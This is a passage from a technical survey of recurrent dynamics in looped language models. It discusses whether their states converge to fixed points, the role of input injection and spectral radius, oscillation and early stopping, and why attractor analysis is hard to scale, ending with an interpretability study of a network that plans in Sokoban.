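| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Converges |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Converges |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Converges |

(Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary model that researchers later converted into a looped one.)

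The distance between a model's current state and its state at loop 128 must reach zero at loop 128 even if the state never settles, so convergence shows in how early the distance falls. After ten loops, 0.1% of the distance remains if each loop halves the distance to a fixed point, compared with 92% if the state drifts in a straight line at constant speed. The three convergent models stabilized very quickly, which is good evidence that they approach a fixed point.

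The state can change within a loop even when the block as a whole has reached a fixed point. Suppose that the block has two layers, $B_1(x) = \tfrac12 x + 1$ and $B_2(x) = \tfrac12 x$. The block has a fixed point at $x = \tfrac23$, where the first layer changes the state to $\tfrac43$ and the second returns it to $\tfrac23$ in every loop. Blayney and colleagues show that whenever a block reaches a fixed point, the state after each layer also stays the same from loop to loop. In the convergent models, the state followed a closed path through the layers and repeated it at every loop.

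As a layer's state settles, its *attention pattern*, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, settles too. Each layer then performs roughly the same computation at every loop. Ouro's attention patterns also looked similar over the first eight loops, but changed when the model ran much longer. A test limited to a few loops could therefore have missed the model's drift.

### Why supplying the input at every loop helps

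The three convergent models receive an encoding of the prompt at every loop (*input injection*), so each prompt acts as a constant input with its own fixed points. In Ouro, the prompt enters only as the starting state. If every starting state converged to the same attractor, the model would lose the information in the prompt.

To isolate the effect of the architecture, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights. All versions without input injection were unstable. Most versions with injection were stable, but not the one that used Ouro's arrangement of *normalization*, the steps that rescale the state to a standard size.

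They explain part of this by separating the update into a linear and a nonlinear part:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e + R(x_t, e),$$

where $e$ is the encoded prompt and $R$ is the nonlinear part. Without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, so the linear part preserves the old state completely. With injection, $A$ comes from a learned matrix. In a wide model, the usual random initial values give $A$ a *spectral radius* (the size of its largest eigenvalue) below 1, so the linear part shrinks the old state.

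After training, the spectral radius was 0.24 for Huginn-0125 and 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 for retrofitted versions of Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2. Blayney and colleagues caution that the equation does not hold for Huginn-0125 or Ouro, which normalize the state itself, so Huginn-0125's 0.24 is not evidence of stability.

Even for the other models, the spectral radius of $A$ leaves out the nonlinear part, so a small radius is not enough to establish that a state will settle or how many attractors there are. For example, $x \to 0.5x + \tanh x$ has $A = 0.5$, but its slope at zero is 1.5, so zero is unstable and there are two attractors near $\pm1.9$.

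Blayney and colleagues replaced $A$ in a small Parcae model with a single number $\rho$ and trained versions with different values, using at most 16 loops. The version with $\rho = 0.25$ predicted about equally well when run for up to 128 loops. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the number of loops used in training. The versions differed only in $\rho$, so this is good evidence that stability allows a model to run for more loops than it did in training.

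### Convergence that isn't real

*Cosine similarity* can make a drifting state appear to converge because it compares only the directions of two vectors. For example, a state that is at $(r, 1)$ after $r$ loops moves one unit per loop, yet its positions at loops 100 and 128, which are 28 units apart, have a cosine similarity above 0.99999. Blayney and colleagues found this problem in random models without input injection, where the state vector grew so long that each update hardly changed its direction.

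They also looked for tokens whose states do not settle. Earlier work on Huginn-0125 had described *orbits*, in which a state circles, and *sliders*, in which it keeps drifting. Across the GSM8K test set, about 0.02% of tokens behaved in one of these ways. When the prompt began with a long description of the assistant's character, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token.

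These counts depend on the chosen thresholds, as Blayney and colleagues acknowledge. They classed a token as settled if its cosine similarity to the final state was at least 0.95 for 90% of the loops, so a small enough orbit would have counted as a fixed point.

### Training models to reach equilibrium

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tried to train Ouro to have stable recurrent dynamics. With direct fine-tuning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 20.5% from its peak after eight loops. When they penalized the spectral radius of the full Jacobian and varied the number of loops during training, the fall shrank to 8.3% and peak accuracy rose by 4%.

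They estimate the spectral radius by multiplying a vector by the Jacobian once, because finding the eigenvalues would take too much computation. In a non-normal network, transient growth can make this estimate misleading.

Yang and colleagues also trained one-layer looped models to add four-digit numbers. When they normalized the whole state, it stayed bounded and approached an attractor, but accuracy still fell as the model ran for more loops. Adding ordinary layers after the loop made the final states cluster more tightly but did not improve the answers.

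Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, return to the idea of solving for an equilibrium. In their *Attractor Models*, an ordinary transformer proposes an output $y_0$. A second, usually smaller, network $T$ then refines it until

$$y^* = T(y^*, y_0) .$$

The solver stops when another step would change the output by less than a set fraction. Training uses the identity in place of the inverse matrix in the deep-equilibrium gradient formula. This takes much less computation, but in one dimension it makes the gradient half the correct size for an eigenvalue of 0.5 and a tenth of the correct size for 0.9, so it underestimates the effect of slow modes.

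Their model with 770 million weights outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion weights that had trained on twice as much text. During training, the first network's proposals also moved closer to the equilibrium, until the solver could be removed with little loss in performance. This is useful for engineering but makes fixed-point analysis less informative, because if the proposal is already close to $y^*$, ordinary layers have computed most of the result before the repeated map begins.

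### Oscillation and early settling

A looped model may oscillate as it approaches a fixed point. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied this in small models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Near solutions, the state of the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) flips from side to side, while the state of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) spirals.

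A slow oscillation can delay everything connected to it. Let $u$ be the oscillating part of the displacement from the fixed point and $e$ the rest:

$$u(t+1) = -0.95\,u(t), \qquad e(t+1) = 0.5\,e(t) + u(t) .$$

Solving these equations gives

$$e(t) = 0.5^t\,\big(e(0) + 0.69\,u(0)\big) - 0.69\,(-0.95)^t\,u(0) .$$

The first term disappears within a few steps, but the second decays as slowly as the oscillation. The table shows how long $e$ takes to settle within 0.01 of zero when it starts at 1.

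| Oscillation at the start | Steps until $e$ settles |
|---|---|
| $u(0) = 1$ | 83 |
| $u(0) = 0.5$ | 70 |
| $u(0) = 0$ | 7 |

Halving the oscillation saves only 13 steps, because it leaves the rate of decay unchanged.

Park and Rusch ran this experiment on the trained models. They let a model run until its state was close to a solution, then used left eigenvectors of the Jacobian to identify the oscillating part of the displacement. They kept all, half or none of that part and let the model continue unchanged. The Jacobian accurately predicted both the response of the rest of the state and the number of steps saved. This is one of the clearest perturbation tests of a linearization, since nothing in the prediction was fitted to the later run. But the test applies only close to a solution, and Park and Rusch chose cases in which the oscillation was the slowest mode.

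Suppressing the oscillation throughout a run was harmful, because doing so before FPRM's answer had stabilized lowered its accuracy. Oscillation can therefore help the model early in a run and delay it later.

They therefore designed a model called QRR, in which some changes to the state cannot affect the answer. Each token's state is a list of complex numbers, and rotating them all by the same angle leaves the output unchanged. A state can keep rotating after the part that affects the answer has settled, so QRR's stopping rule ignores these rotations.

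On a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles, QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps and FPRM after 122. Of the runs that stopped, 0.1% of QRR's and 8.9% of FPRM's had a wrong answer. QRR also carries momentum from one step to the next, which FPRM does not. Removing momentum lowered QRR's accuracy from 97.9% to 87.8% but hardly changed when it stopped, which suggests that momentum does not explain the early stopping.

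### Limits of scale

Looped models apply the same map repeatedly, unlike ordinary transformers, but their size and the variety of their inputs still make a full analysis difficult. In a looped model with input injection, the whole prompt changes the system, so each prompt has its own fixed points and an analysis of one maths problem may not apply to the next. The recurrent networks that classified reviews could reuse one line attractor for every text, with words acting as brief inputs.

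The Jacobian is also very large. With 500 tokens and 2,048 numbers per token, the state has about a million components, so its Jacobian has about a trillion entries and would take two terabytes to store at two bytes per entry. By comparison, the largest separatrix test described earlier used 64 units.

In a language model, a token's state depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian is block triangular. Its eigenvalues are those of its 500 diagonal blocks, one per token, each with about four million entries. That makes it feasible to calculate them for a few tokens. But the eigenvalues leave out the effect of one token on another, which can make a perturbation grow for many loops before it decays.

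Rapidly changing inputs also make fixed-point analysis harder. A state-space model receives a new token at every step, so its state may never come close to the fixed point for any of them. A looped model's state has time to settle for each token, but the next token changes the system again.

Large models also perform many computations at once, and a list of fixed points describes them poorly. For example, a network that stores thirty independent bits the way the three-bit network does has about a billion attractors. It is better described as thirty copies of one simple mechanism, but nobody could recognize that from a list of a billion points, and a search from sampled states would find only a tiny fraction of them.

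Some looped models run too few loops to settle. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 20 billion weights that apply each layer twice before moving to the next. If each application halved the distance to a fixed point, a quarter of that distance would remain after two. They used so few loops because looping a whole model four times during training takes about as much computation as training an ordinary model four times its size. They report better results than an ordinary transformer with the same training time, so large looped models can be useful without approaching an equilibrium.

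Convergence shows when a computation has stopped but not what it computed. FPRM's state, for example, often settled on a wrong Sudoku solution. To find out what happens during the loops, Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions from the state after each layer. In Huginn-0125, these classifiers became much more accurate over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. The early loops therefore added useful information, which the distance to a fixed point does not measure.

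### A network that plans without an attractor account

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained recurrent networks to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The networks are *convolutional*, meaning that they apply the same small sets of weights, called *kernels*, at every square of the board. Later work found that such a network solves more levels if it can process the opening position several times before it moves. The input stays constant during these steps, so one could search for fixed points, but every level would have different ones.

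In 2025 Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues instead examined the network's *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square. They found that some channels represent directions. High activity at a square in one of these channels encodes a plan to move the player or a box in that direction from there. Some kernels extend these plans from square to square, forwards and backwards. When plans conflict, their strengths determine which one remains.

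This account applies to new levels because the kernels are the same everywhere on the board. A list of fixed points would at best show the finished plan for each level. The two descriptions are compatible, as Jensen and colleagues' handcrafted planning network illustrates. The Sokoban network was easier to interpret than a language model in one respect, because every number in a channel belongs to a known square of the board, whereas the components of a language model's state have no such labels. Taufeeque and colleagues still describe their account as partial, even though the network has only about a million weights.
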